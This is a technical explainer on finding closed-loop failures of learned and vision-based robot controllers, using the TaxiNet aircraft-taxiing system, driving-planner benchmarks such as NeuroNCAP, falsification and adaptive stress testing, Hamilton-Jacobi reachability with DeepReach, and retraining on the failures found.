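# Stress-testing vision-based and learned robot controllers, and retraining them on the failures found

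## What counts as a closed-loop failure, and the cycle of testing and retraining

A learned controller, which robotics papers also call a policy, is a program that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions, at least partly by using a trained neural network. Many of these controllers use camera images, for example to plan a car's path, taxi a small aircraft with a wing camera, or guide a robot arm to an object. A controller that does well on average can still crash the robot in situations that ordinary tests rarely reach, so engineers search for those situations, mostly in simulators, and retrain the controller on what they find.

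Here, a failure is a run in which the robot carries out its controller's decisions and enters a state that the engineers marked as unsafe beforehand, such as a collision or a wheel off the runway. A misread image counts as a failure only if it leads to such a state.

### The loop and its parts

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) describe the loop in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. The robot has a state x, such as its position and heading, and its surroundings have properties d, such as the time of day or the cloud cover. A sensor S turns these into an image, I = S(x, d), and the controller π turns the image into an action, u = π(I). The action moves the robot to a new state according to its dynamics, meaning the physics of the vehicle, and the new state produces a new image. The loop is called "closed" because each action affects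 the next image, and this feedback can make errors build up or cancel out.

The last part of the setup is a set O of unsafe states. A starting state x is unsafe if the run from x touches O before a chosen time limit. A scenario is the complete setting for one run: the starting state, the surroundings and the behaviour of any other vehicles or people.

TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, makes a good worked example because it is so small. Its job is to keep a taxiing Cessna 208B on the centreline of a runway. A camera on the right wing looks ahead, and a neural network estimates two numbers from each picture: the sideways distance p from the centreline in metres, and the angle θ between the aircraft's heading and the runway in degrees. In the version that Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) analysed in *Verification of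 Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, the network receives a grey image of only 8 by 16 pixels. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The rule is proportional, so the aircraft steers back harder the further it is from the line or the more it points away from it. The taxi speed v is 5 m/s, and the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 m. Each time step Δt adds vΔt·sin θ to the distance p from the line and (v/L)Δt·tan φ to the heading θ. The images come from X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator.

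For one of their runways, Chakraborty and colleagues defined the unsafe states as |p| ≥ 10 m, where the aircraft leaves the tarmac. Boeing's requirement was much stricter, that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, relaxed this requirement for runs that began up to 8 m away. They gave the aircraft ten seconds to come within 1.5 m and required it to stay there. In about 4,000 random runs, the aircraft violated the relaxed requirement 45% of the time and left the runway 9% of the time. The failure rate for the same controller in the same runs thus differs fivefold depending on the choice of unsafe set, so comparisons between studies should account for how each defines failure.

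Chakraborty and colleagues hold the surroundings, d, fixed for a whole run. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which also uses aircraft taxiing as a case study, lets conditions such as lighting change at every step, so each state has many possible successors. This difference matters because a controller that works under any constant lighting could still fail when the lighting changes during a run.

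### Why accurate perception does not settle safety

The size of an error is only loosely related to its consequences, as the steering rule shows. Suppose the aircraft is rolling parallel to the centreline, 3 m away from it, and the network estimates the distance as 9 m. The rule then commands 6.7° of steering instead of the correct 2.2°, so the aircraft turns in the right direction but too sharply. Even if the network kept tripling every distance, the aircraft would overshoot the centreline by about half a metre and then settle on it.

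If the aircraft instead starts 9 m from the centreline, pointing 15° outwards, the rule with perfect estimates still turns it round at about 9.9 m, just inside the 10 m edge. If the network underestimates the distance by 3 m, the aircraft crosses the edge within two seconds. This error is half as large as in the harmless case, but it matters here because the aircraft starts close to the edge and is heading towards it.

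Chakraborty and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. They marked every state in which the error in TaxiNet's estimate exceeded a threshold and compared these with the states from which the aircraft leaves the runway. The two sets did not match. The aircraft taxied safely from one starting state with a large error and ran off the side from another with a small error. Raising or lowering the threshold changed which states were mismatched but did not eliminate the mismatch. Using disagreement among five separately trained networks as the warning sign did not help either, because the networks agreed on wrong estimates in some dangerous states and disagreed in some harmless ones.

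The order in which errors occur also matters. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of driving networks and compared each network's average steering error on recorded data with its driving in the CARLA simulator. The relation was weak, and two networks with the same average error could drive very differently. They explain that errors scattered to the left and right make a car weave slightly, while a steady bias to one side eventually makes it crash. An average over separate images cannot distinguish the two. Some of their alternative measures tracked driving quality over 60% better than the usual mean squared error. Measuring error on images from side-facing cameras also helped.

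Open-loop testing compares a controller's outputs with recorded answers without carrying out those outputs. It is easy to run and repeatable, and it has long been common for end-to-end planners, the networks that turn camera images into a planned path for a car. The usual measure is displacement error, the distance in metres between the planned path and the one the human driver took. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, identifies the structural flaw that an open-loop test scores the planner in the states the human driver visited, whereas a closed-loop test scores it in the states its own actions lead to. If the human driver never drifted towards the kerb, for example, the recordings don't show how to recover from doing so.

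Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners very differently. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop driving score across seven planners, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a sample. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven but the second-worst driving score. The order was different again in *DriveE2E* (2025), another closed-loop benchmark, where UniAD drove best even though VAD had a smaller displacement error. The weakest planner in that comparison was the same under both tests, so open-loop error still carries some information about closed-loop performance.

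Newer open-loop scores track closed-loop performance better. The NAVSIM benchmark checks a planned four-second path for collisions, departures from the road and lack of progress. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between its score and closed-loop driving score. This is limited evidence about crashes, because it rests on eight data points from published tables and the driving score rewards progress and penalises slowness as well as collisions. NAVSIM's collision component correlated with the driving score at only 0.45, partly because nearly all the planners scored above 98 out of 100 on that component. One cautious planner, SafeDrive, came third in open loop and fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving slowly.

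### NeuroNCAP

Several studies of planner safety report results on *NeuroNCAP*, a closed-loop benchmark that Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) introduced. It is named after Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards new cars up to five stars for crash safety. The benchmark starts from 14 recorded drives in nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving. A neural renderer fitted to each recording produces photorealistic camera views from positions the original car never occupied. At each step, the renderer supplies images, the planner proposes a path, separate software converts the path into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model moves the car.

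Each scenario puts the car on course for a collision in about four seconds. In the stationary scenarios, another vehicle stands in the lane, and the car can brake or steer around it. In the frontal scenarios, an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the lane, and braking only softens the impact, so the car has to swerve. In the side scenarios, a vehicle crosses from the left or right. Ljungbergh and colleagues run every scenario 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed.

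The benchmark yields two figures. The collision rate is the share of runs that end in a collision. (The paper's text mistakenly defines it as the share without one, and so does *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), a later study that uses the benchmark, but in both papers' tables lower is better.) The NeuroNCAP score gives 5 points for a run without a collision and otherwise 4·max(0, 1 − v_i/v_r), where v_i is the impact speed and v_r is the impact speed if the car had done nothing. A run that halves the impact speed therefore earns 2 points, and one that doesn't reduce it earns 0.

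In the first tests, UniAD and VAD hit the stationary vehicle in roughly nine out of ten runs when no added safety step corrected their paths, although their perception outputs had located it in nearly every case. Ljungbergh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark contains no pedestrian threats or rain, and that the other vehicle follows a fixed course whatever the car does. They call a good result necessary but not sufficient for high-quality driving.

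### Three things a search can look for

NeuroNCAP's scenarios were laid out by hand. A search automates that work, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three aims for such a search. Let w be the sequence of everything the tester may vary during a run, such as gusts, glare or another car's swerves, and let p(w) be the likelihood of that sequence in the real world. The adversary is whatever chooses w to make the controller fail.

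Falsification searches for any w that leads to a violation of the safety requirement. Most-likely failure analysis finds the w with the highest p(w) among those that lead to a violation. Failure probability estimation estimates how often a violation occurs when w follows its natural distribution, which is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 for a failed run and 0 for a safe one.

One kind of search cannot replace another. A falsification run may find 500 crashes without showing whether such a crash happens once a day or once a century. The other two aims require a model of p(w), and their results are only as good as that model. Estimating a probability also takes many runs when failures are rare. If one run in a million fails, ten million plain random runs yield about ten failures. Falsification can be enough for retraining, because it supplies examples to learn from, but a claim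 that the retrained controller crashes less often in service requires a probability. A search that finds no failures raises confidence in the controller but does not prove that it is safe. Proof requires formal verification, which covers every possible run but often cannot handle systems of this size.

### From a failure to a better controller

After a search finds failures, someone has to check that they are worth learning from. A failure is valid if the scenario could really occur and the simulated images resemble what a camera would record. It is solvable if some feasible action would have avoided it. Chakraborty and colleagues found many failures that began so close to the runway's edge that the aircraft could not have turned back in time, even with better perception.

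To guard against unsolvable cases, Fremont and colleagues restricted the starting positions so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline within ten seconds. They then reran the failures they had found with the true distance and angle in place of the network's estimates, and every run met the requirement. This showed that the steering rule was adequate and that the network's estimates had caused all the failures.

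Next, the failure has to be turned into a training signal. This is easy for TaxiNet because the simulator holds the true distance and angle for every image, and those two numbers serve as the label, the correct answer for the network to learn. An end-to-end planner needs a whole safe path as its label, which a person or another program has to produce. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a label. The controller tries actions in the dangerous scenario and receives a reward that depends on the outcome, so the reward has to reflect safe driving accurately.

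Retraining can start from scratch or from the existing network. The second option, called fine-tuning, usually uses a small added dataset and takes less computation. It risks catastrophic forgetting, in which an adjustment that fixes a rare case spoils common ones, because the same internal weights produce the network's behaviour in all situations. The standard precaution is to mix the failures with ordinary data in carefully chosen proportions. Chakraborty and colleagues added failure images to TaxiNet's original training set and duplicated them enough to have an effect without crowding out the rest, but the new controller still did worse than the old one from some starting states. In one of Fremont and colleagues' experiments, adding images of the spot where the aircraft kept failing lowered the share of successful runs from 82% to 73%.

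For that reason, the retrained controller has to be tested on new scenarios, including ordinary ones. Rerunning the old failures shows only whether the network has learned those particular examples. Chakraborty and colleagues, for instance, also tested their retrained controller at an airport that had contributed no failure images. The search for failures then starts again on the new controller, because retraining may have created new weaknesses. In principle the cycle repeats until the controller meets its safety standard, but both of these TaxiNet studies completed it once.

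## Searching simulations for a run that fails

A black-box search sets up a scenario, runs the controller in a simulator and records what happens, without reading the network's weights or the simulator's code. It therefore works with almost any controller and simulator. However, it can't use the network's internals as gradient search does, and it tries runs one at a time, whereas reachability analysis computes the whole set of unsafe starting states.

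The simplest search runs randomly drawn scenarios until the controller fails in one. When failures are rare, the tester learns very little from most of these runs, because a "safe" result doesn't distinguish a near miss from an uneventful drive. A guided search needs a score that falls as a run gets closer to failure.

### Scoring how close a run came to failure

Falsification tools commonly use robustness as this score. Engineers write the safety requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, and fixed rules turn the formula into a number. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, give the example of a car that must always stay more than 5 m from the obstacle ahead. For a requirement to keep a distance of at least d, where x_t is the distance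 at time t, the robustness is

ρ = min over t of (x_t − d)

The value is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if the run violated it. Suppose the simulator records gaps of 14, 10, 7, 5.8 and 8 m, one per second. With d = 5 m, the margins are 9, 5, 2, 0.8 and 3 m, so ρ, the smallest margin, is 0.8. In a second run, the car ahead brakes a little harder and the gaps are 14, 9, 6, 4.5 and 7 m. Now ρ = −0.5, and the search has found a failure. Even if the second run had scored 0.3, the drop from 0.8 would have shown that harder braking was worth exploring.

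Longer requirements follow the same pattern. "And" takes the smaller of two robustness values, "or" takes the larger, and "at some point" takes the maximum over time instead of the minimum. Two aircraft, for example, must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. If h and v are the two separations in feet, then

ρ = min over t of max(h_t − 500, v_t − 100)

With this formula, while the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally, the inner value is 1,500 whether the vertical gap is 1,000 feet or zero, so bringing their altitudes together does not change the score. Corso and colleagues note in their survey that quantities with large values can dominate the score in this way. Dividing each quantity by its range helps, if the tester knows the range. Robustness also changes abruptly because it depends only on the worst moment of a run. Some researchers therefore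 replace the minimum with a smooth approximation.

A precise formula can still express the wrong requirement. For example, it may count a crash as a failure even when the adversary rams a car that cannot escape. The Toyota Research Institute of North America similarly says in a set of slides that "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement and that engineers have to state the exceptions formally. Some testers also add a penalty to the score when the adversary breaks traffic rules.

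### Choosing the next run

With robustness ρ as the score, falsification becomes a minimisation problem. The search looks for the disturbances w that make ρ as low as possible and can stop at the first value below zero. This is difficult because w can be long. An adversary that sets another car's steering and acceleration ten times a second for 20 seconds makes 400 choices. Testers often shorten w, for example by choosing the other car's speed at five moments and joining the points with straight lines, but they then miss failures that need quicker changes.

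Bayesian optimisation suits simulations that take a lot of time or computing power. It fits a surrogate, usually a statistical model called a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untried scenario, the surrogate gives a predicted robustness and an uncertainty. The algorithm uses both to pick a scenario, runs it, refits the surrogate and repeats. One common rule subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the prediction and picks the scenario with the lowest result. If the multiple is two, a scenario with a prediction of 3 m and an uncertainty of 0.5 m scores 2 m, while one with a prediction of 4 m and an uncertainty of 2 m scores 0 m. The algorithm runs the second scenario, which is predicted to be safer but could turn out much worse. Gaussian processes become unwieldy with many parameters or many runs, so some versions fit separate local models to promising regions.

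The cross-entropy method maintains a probability distribution over scenarios instead of a model of the score. It draws a batch of perhaps 100 scenarios, runs them all and keeps those with the lowest robustness, often the bottom 1% to 20%. It then refits the distribution to those scenarios and draws the next batch from it. If a pedestrian stepped out after about three seconds in all the worst runs, the next batch concentrates around that timing. With suitable weights, the same procedure can estimate a failure probability. A single bell-shaped distribution handles separate groups of failures badly, because its centre ends up between them.

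Evolutionary algorithms work on a population of scenarios. In each generation, scenarios with low robustness are more likely to become parents. Crossover joins parts of two parents, such as the first half of one car's manoeuvre and the second half of another's, and mutation changes a few values at random. These heuristics don't guarantee the best solution, but they can handle very large input spaces. Breach and S-TaLiRo, two widely used open-source falsification toolboxes, include them.

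All three methods tend to settle near one low point of the score. That is enough to prove that a controller can fail, but near-identical crashes make poor training data. Quality-diversity search is designed to find a varied collection of scenarios instead. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The tester picks two or three descriptive features, such as the other car's speed and the time of day, and divides each into intervals. Ten intervals for each of two features give a grid of 100 cells. Each cell holds at most one scenario, the one with the lowest robustness found so far for that combination of features.

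The algorithm picks a filled cell at random, mutates its scenario, runs the result and works out which cell the new scenario belongs in. If that cell is empty or holds a scenario with higher robustness, the new scenario is stored there. A severe collision at noon therefore can't replace a mild one at night. The finished grid shows the conditions in which the controller failed and how close it came to failing in the others. The choice of features affects which failures the grid keeps. A grid of speed and time of day puts a rear-end crash and a sideswipe at the same speed and hour in the same cell, and keeps only one of them. Adding a third feature with ten intervals would raise the number of cells to 1,000, which would take more runs to fill. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) instead promotes variety with curiosity, a technique that rewards a search for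 reaching unfamiliar situations.

### Adaptive stress testing

The optimisers above usually fix a whole scenario before the run starts. Adaptive stress testing (AST) instead chooses the disturbances step by step during the run, searching for the most likely failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes this search as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a decision-maker picks an action in each state, the state changes and a reward follows. In AST, the decision-maker is an adversary whose actions are the disturbances. In one example, a car 35 m from a crosswalk approaches at 11.2 m/s while a pedestrian begins to cross. At every step, the adversary sets the pedestrian's movement and the errors in the car's sensors.

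The reward combines two goals. In the version that Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) use in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, the adversary receives

- 0 when the run reaches a failure
- log p(a) at each ordinary step, where p(a) is the likelihood of the disturbance a
- −α − β × (distance from failure) when the run ends without a failure

The reward uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward for a run that fails is the logarithm of the likelihood of its whole sequence of disturbances. For example, a crash that needs three disturbances with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 has a joint probability of 0.01 and a total reward of −4.6. A crash with a joint probability of 0.001 has a total reward of −6.9. If α is 10,000, a run without a crash gets less than −10,000. Every failure therefore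 ranks above every safe run, and likelier failures rank above less likely ones. The distance term guides the search before it has found any failure.

Two kinds of solver are common. Monte Carlo tree search stores the sequences of disturbances it has tried as a branching tree. It works down from the starting state and, at each branching point, takes the disturbance with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c·√(log N(s) / N(s, a))

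Here Q(s, a) is the average total reward after disturbance a in state s, N(s) and N(s, a) count earlier visits, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is large for disturbances that the search has rarely tried. At the end of a known branch, the algorithm adds a new disturbance, completes the run with default choices and updates the averages along the path. Deep reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network to pick disturbances from the current state. The trained network can work from many starting states, but training it usually takes more runs than the tree search.

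Path-planning algorithms also build a failing run step by step. A rapidly exploring random tree repeatedly picks a random target state, finds the nearest state reached in earlier runs and applies a disturbance that moves the system towards the target. This spreads the search over many states, but it requires a simulator that can restart or exactly replay a run. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* applies planning to controllers with high-dimensional sensor input by wrapping the system under test in a larger "meta-system" and planning a trajectory for the meta-system.

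### Two experiments from 2020

Julian and colleagues tested adaptive stress testing (AST) on a taxiing controller much like TaxiNet, with the same 128-pixel images. In 400 ordinary simulator runs under four cloud conditions, the aircraft was always within about 1 m of the centreline after 20 seconds. The adversary could then alter each image, one per second, changing every pixel by up to δ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A run counted as a failure if the aircraft ended up more than 10 m from the centreline.

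Even 128 pixels allow too many alterations for tree search. Julian and colleagues therefore reduced the adversary's choice to one number, the strength and direction of the push. For each strength, a verification program called Marabou computed the alteration that pushed the steering command furthest to one side. Marabou reads the network's weights, so the search treated only the simulator as a black box.

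Tree search, which could only choose a full-strength push to the left or right at each step, found no failure at δ = 0.027 but found one that took 26 steps at 0.028. At 0.04, constant pushes to the left took the aircraft off the runway in 11 steps. In the failure at 0.035, the alterations first turned the aircraft right and then sharply back to the left, so that it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When Julian and colleagues repeated the attack from other points along the runway, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed between dashes. They also tried replacing Marabou with the strongest of 5,000 random alterations per image, which took about as long to find. At the same δ, the aircraft never strayed beyond 5 m.

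These may not be the most likely failures, for two reasons. First, the likelihood of an alteration depended only on its strength, so an image computed to mislead the network was treated as no rarer than random speckle of the same strength. The random trials suggest that it is far rarer. Second, the search missed likelier failures. When tree search had six options per step at δ = 0.035, including the original two, it returned a 46-step failure that was much less likely than the 21-step failure it had found with only those two. Deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, did better with six options and found a failure in 27 steps, but it took 24 to 36 hours, compared with one to six for tree search.

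In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) used a neural network as the adversary and had it drive the lead car on a straight highway. They tested two other networks, each of which had to follow that car at a gap of two seconds. One had learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, and both received speeds and the gap directly instead of camera images. The adversary's reward was 1 divided by the gap in seconds, so the reward rose as the follower got closer. Limits on the adversary's speed and acceleration kept its driving plausible.

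In 100,000 episodes of up to five minutes each, the adversary caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation-trained network and 16 with the other. Earlier ten-hour tests with hand-designed manoeuvres had produced no collisions. The imitation-trained network had looked safer in those tests because its gap to the lead car never fell below 1.7 seconds, while the other's fell to 1.1. The adversarial test revealed that the imitation-trained network crashed because it kept accelerating whenever the gap exceeded two seconds, even while the lead car was braking.

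However, the two kinds of test had very different amounts of driving time. The adversary drove for more than 8,000 simulated hours. In the speed range on which both networks had trained, it took an average of 563 episodes, or up to 47 hours of driving, to have its first collision with the imitation-trained network, so ten hours would probably have been too short for the adversary as well. Kuutti and colleagues don't compare the adversary with random driving of the same length, so the experiment shows that the weakness exists but not how much the learned adversary speeds up its discovery.

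*Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) makes the adversary's aggressiveness adjustable. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies black-box safety assessment to maritime systems and cites a 2025 version of adaptive stress testing (AST) that uses an evolutionary algorithm to test collision avoidance at sea.

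### Making camera images searchable

Marabou could handle TaxiNet-sized images, but ordinary camera images are far larger. Dreossi and colleagues point out that there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels. Most searches avoid this space by varying the scene and using the simulator to render the image.

Scenic is a programming language for describing such scenes. An engineer can write that a parked car stands close to the kerb at a slight angle at some time between noon and six. Each program defines a probability distribution over scenes, from which Scenic draws concrete examples. VerifAI, a companion toolkit, runs each scene in a simulator, computes the robustness of the run and uses the result to choose the next scene. Fremont and colleagues found TaxiNet's failures with these two tools, using parameters such as the time of day, the clouds and the aircraft's starting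 position. The search varied a few parameters instead of individual pixels, so each failure came with a description that an engineer can read. However, the search can only find failures that its parameters describe, so it won't test skid marks on the runway unless a parameter controls them. *CORTEX-AVD* (2025) is a more recent framework for exploring rare driving situations.

Compositional falsification narrows the search further by splitting the system in two. Dreossi and colleagues apply it to an emergency braking system in which a neural network classifies camera images and a conventional controller applies the brakes. They first replace the network with two imaginary versions, one always right and one always wrong, and run an ordinary falsification tool on each. They then keep only the region where the car is safe with the first version and crashes with the second. Outside that region,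 the car either crashes even with perfect classification or stays safe even when every classification is wrong, so the network's errors are not the cause of any crash.

A separate analyser then searches only that region for images that the real network misclassifies, which takes little compute because it needs no driving simulation. The full simulator checks whether each error causes a crash. If none does, the falsification tool revises the region and the two programs continue. The method needs a component whose answers are clearly right or wrong, and an end-to-end planner has none. Also, the two extremes cover every case only if more errors always make the car less safe. A network that alternates between right and wrong answers could cause a failure that neither extreme reveals.

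Traffic scenes can also be too complex to search because they contain many vehicles. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, studied a car turning left across traffic with four other vehicles. They split the scene into four pairs, each with the tested car and one other vehicle. For each pair, they worked backwards from collisions to find how likely a crash was from every state, then trained a small neural network to combine the four probabilities. Disturbances drawn with this guidance led to a collision in 22% of runs, compared with 0.27% for the cross-entropy method and 0.11% for plain random runs. In one of the failures, another vehicle signalled a turn but drove straight on, and the tested car pulled out in front of it.

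These rates cover only the finished search, not the work of preparing it. The tested driver followed hand-written rules rather than a trained network. To keep the problem manageable, only one of the other vehicles could deviate at each step, which cut the possible disturbances from 2,401 to 28 but excluded failures that need two vehicles to deviate in the same step.

Multi-fidelity search saves computation by doing much of its exploration in a simplified simulator and using a slower, more accurate one for promising cases. The method in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) passes information in both directions, so results from the accurate simulator also correct the simple one. Early in the search, it found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search with the accurate simulator alone, but the advantage disappeared once both searches had converged.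 The test world was a 4 by 4 grid in which the simple simulator left out some puddles, so the result is weak evidence about photorealistic driving. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) cites 2025 robotics papers on multi-fidelity sampling and on the resources each test requires.

### Limits of black-box search

The number of runs needed to try every combination of parameter values grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Suppose each run takes ten seconds. Trying every combination of ten values for each of five parameters takes 100,000 runs, or about 12 days on one computer. With ten parameters, it takes ten billion runs, or more than 3,000 years. Guided search skips most of these combinations, but it is also more likely to miss a failure as parameters are added. Better controllers make the problem harder because their failures are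 rarer and the search has fewer near misses to follow.

A search may also keep finding the same failure. In Kuutti and colleagues' experiment, each training run of the adversary converged on one way of causing collisions, and that way varied between runs. Restarting the search several times therefore reveals more weaknesses, but takes proportionally more computation. Once the search has converged on a failure, Beard and Baheri instead lower the reward at its most decisive step, which raised the number of failures by as much as 15%. A long list of failures still doesn't show what they have in common. Anthony Corso's thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, addresses this by searching for short signal temporal logic formulas that describe the failures.

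When an optimiser chooses the runs and none fails, the tester cannot use the number of runs to bound the failure rate, because the runs are not a random sample. If 3,000 runs drawn independently from realistic conditions all end safely, by contrast, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails under those conditions. After an optimised search, testers can instead measure how well the runs cover the space of scenarios, for example by the size of the largest region that contains no test. A failure can still lie between two tested points, much as the taxiing attack worked only from some positions along the runway.

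## Computing the set of unsafe starting states: the aircraft taxiing case

Reachability analysis computes the set of unsafe starting states, called the backward reachable tube. For TaxiNet, the tube contains every combination of position and heading from which the aircraft leaves the runway within a given time.

### The value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the tube by solving a differential equation. It starts from a function l(x), the signed distance between the state x and the unsafe set, which is positive outside the set and zero or negative inside it. For a runway whose edges lie 10 m from the centreline, l(x) = 10 − |p|, where p is the aircraft's sideways distance from the line. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l that a run reaches if it is in state x at time t and continues until the time limit T:

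V(x, t) = min over τ from t to T of l(state at time τ)

V(x, 0) is the robustness of the requirement to stay on the runway, as a function of the starting state x. In the earlier example of an aircraft that starts 9 m from the centreline and turns back at 9.9 m, l is 1 m at the start but V is 0.1 m. With the 3 m underestimate that takes the aircraft over the edge, V is negative. The tube is the set of states where V(x, 0) ≤ 0.

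Simulating a run from every state would give V, but there is a shortcut. If x′ is the state a short time Δt after x, then

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), V(x′, t + Δt) }

because the worst moment of a run is either now or later. At the time limit V equals l, so a computer can start there and work backwards, using values it already has. As Δt shrinks towards zero, the rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman variational inequality:

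min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, u), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

Here f(x, u) is how fast the state changes under the control u, and ∇V is the slope of V along each state variable. The first term in the braces is how fast V changes along the run. It is zero while the worst moment is still ahead, because the minimum stays the same until then. The second term is zero when the worst moment is now. Neither term can be negative, and at least one is always zero.

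*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) uses the general form of the method, in which u is the best possible control and a disturbance such as wind is the worst possible. Testing an existing controller is simpler, because u is whatever that controller commands.

### From images to a few state variables

Solving the equation requires the controller's command at each state. This is difficult to get with a camera in the loop, because no formula links the aircraft's position to the image the camera takes there. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, instead sampled the commands on a 101 × 101 × 101 grid over the aircraft's sideways distance, distance along the runway and heading. At each of the roughly one million points, X-Plane rendered the view from the wing, TaxiNet estimated the position and heading, and the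 steering rule gave the command. The equation solver only uses commands at grid points, so it required no other information about the camera or the network.

This turns a search over images into a search over three numbers. For a given time of day and weather, each state produces one image, so finding the unsafe states also finds the images that lead to failure.

The method also requires less rendering. Ordinary simulation renders a new image at every step of every run, even when many runs pass through nearly the same place. The grid method renders each view once, and the backward calculation connects the views into runs. The whole analysis took Chakraborty and Bansal 6.5 hours. They estimated that simulating a run from every grid point, at about six seconds per run, would have taken 67.5 days.

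### DeepReach

A grid with 101 points per variable has about a million points for three variables and about ten billion for five. Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit for standard grid methods at about five variables. Their alternative, DeepReach, stores the value function in a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate V̂(x, t).

Training this network doesn't require a set of correct answers, because the equation itself provides the error signal. The training loss has two parts:

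- |V̂(x, T) − l(x)|, the error at the time limit, where the correct value is simply l(x)
- |min{ ∂V̂/∂t + ∇V̂ · f, l − V̂ }|, the amount by which V̂ violates the equation at a randomly chosen state and time

The first part is necessary because a constant lower than every l(x) would also satisfy the equation. Training starts at the time limit and moves gradually to earlier times, so that the correct final values spread backwards. The network uses sine functions instead of the more common ReLU units because the loss depends on the slopes of V̂, and the slope of a ReLU network changes only in jumps.

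Bansal and Tomlin tested DeepReach on a two-vehicle pursuit problem with three state variables that has an almost exact solution. After 16 hours of training, DeepReach put 0.43% of the volume on the wrong side of the tube's boundary. When they described the same pursuit with six variables, training took 17 hours and the accuracy was similar. They also applied DeepReach to problems with nine and ten variables, but had no exact solutions to compare against.

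### TaxiNet's failures by day and night

Chakraborty and colleagues used DeepReach to compute one tube that covers several conditions. They added the time of day (morning, evening or night) and the cloud cover (clear or overcast) to the three state variables, and set the time limit to ten seconds. They trained a separate DeepReach network for each of five runways because training a single network for all of them was unstable.

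For one runway, the computation used about a million samples and took 15 hours. Training DeepReach took two hours, and rendering images and running TaxiNet took most of the rest. Simulating a run from every sample would have taken an estimated 70 days. However, solving the same problem on a grid would have taken only about 19 hours, so most of the saving came from the reachability method and little from the neural network. The neural network's advantage over the grid should grow with more variables, but the taxiing case is too small to show this.

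The tubes revealed two failures with opposite causes. On a runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State, the morning tube was unusually large for aircraft that started right of the centreline, 110 m along the runway. The images from one of these runs showed a painted marking at the side of the runway. TaxiNet mistook it for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the tarmac. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting state.

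Further along the runway, at 190 m, aircraft that started near the left edge taxied safely in the morning but ran off at night because the centreline was barely visible in the dark. Cloud cover made little difference, probably because TaxiNet blurs and shrinks each image before using it.

Chakraborty and Bansal had already tested the explanation for the daytime failure in their first study. They covered the marking with a patch in the colour of the runway, and the aircraft completed the run. They also blended the bright morning marking into night-time images, and TaxiNet's position error grew as they made the marking brighter. These experiments are stronger evidence than the images alone because they changed only the marking.

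In the same study, random simulation needed an average of 145 runs to hit the marking failure once. At six seconds per run, that is about 15 minutes, compared with 6.5 hours for the tube analysis. But the tube maps the whole failure region and lets testers compare conditions. The marking failure stood out because the morning and night tubes had different shapes, whereas a tester with a list of random crashes would have had to notice what a few of them had in common.

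Chakraborty and Bansal also computed a tube for a hypothetical TaxiNet with perfect estimates. This ideal tube was smaller than the real TaxiNet's tube and lay entirely inside it. The states in the real tube but outside the ideal one lead to failures that retraining the network could fix.

### One round of retraining

To retrain TaxiNet, Chakraborty and colleagues collected images from the unsafe regions at Grant County, in clear conditions in the morning and at night. They labelled these images with the true position and heading, duplicated them, and mixed the copies into the original public dataset. They then continued training the existing network with the original settings.

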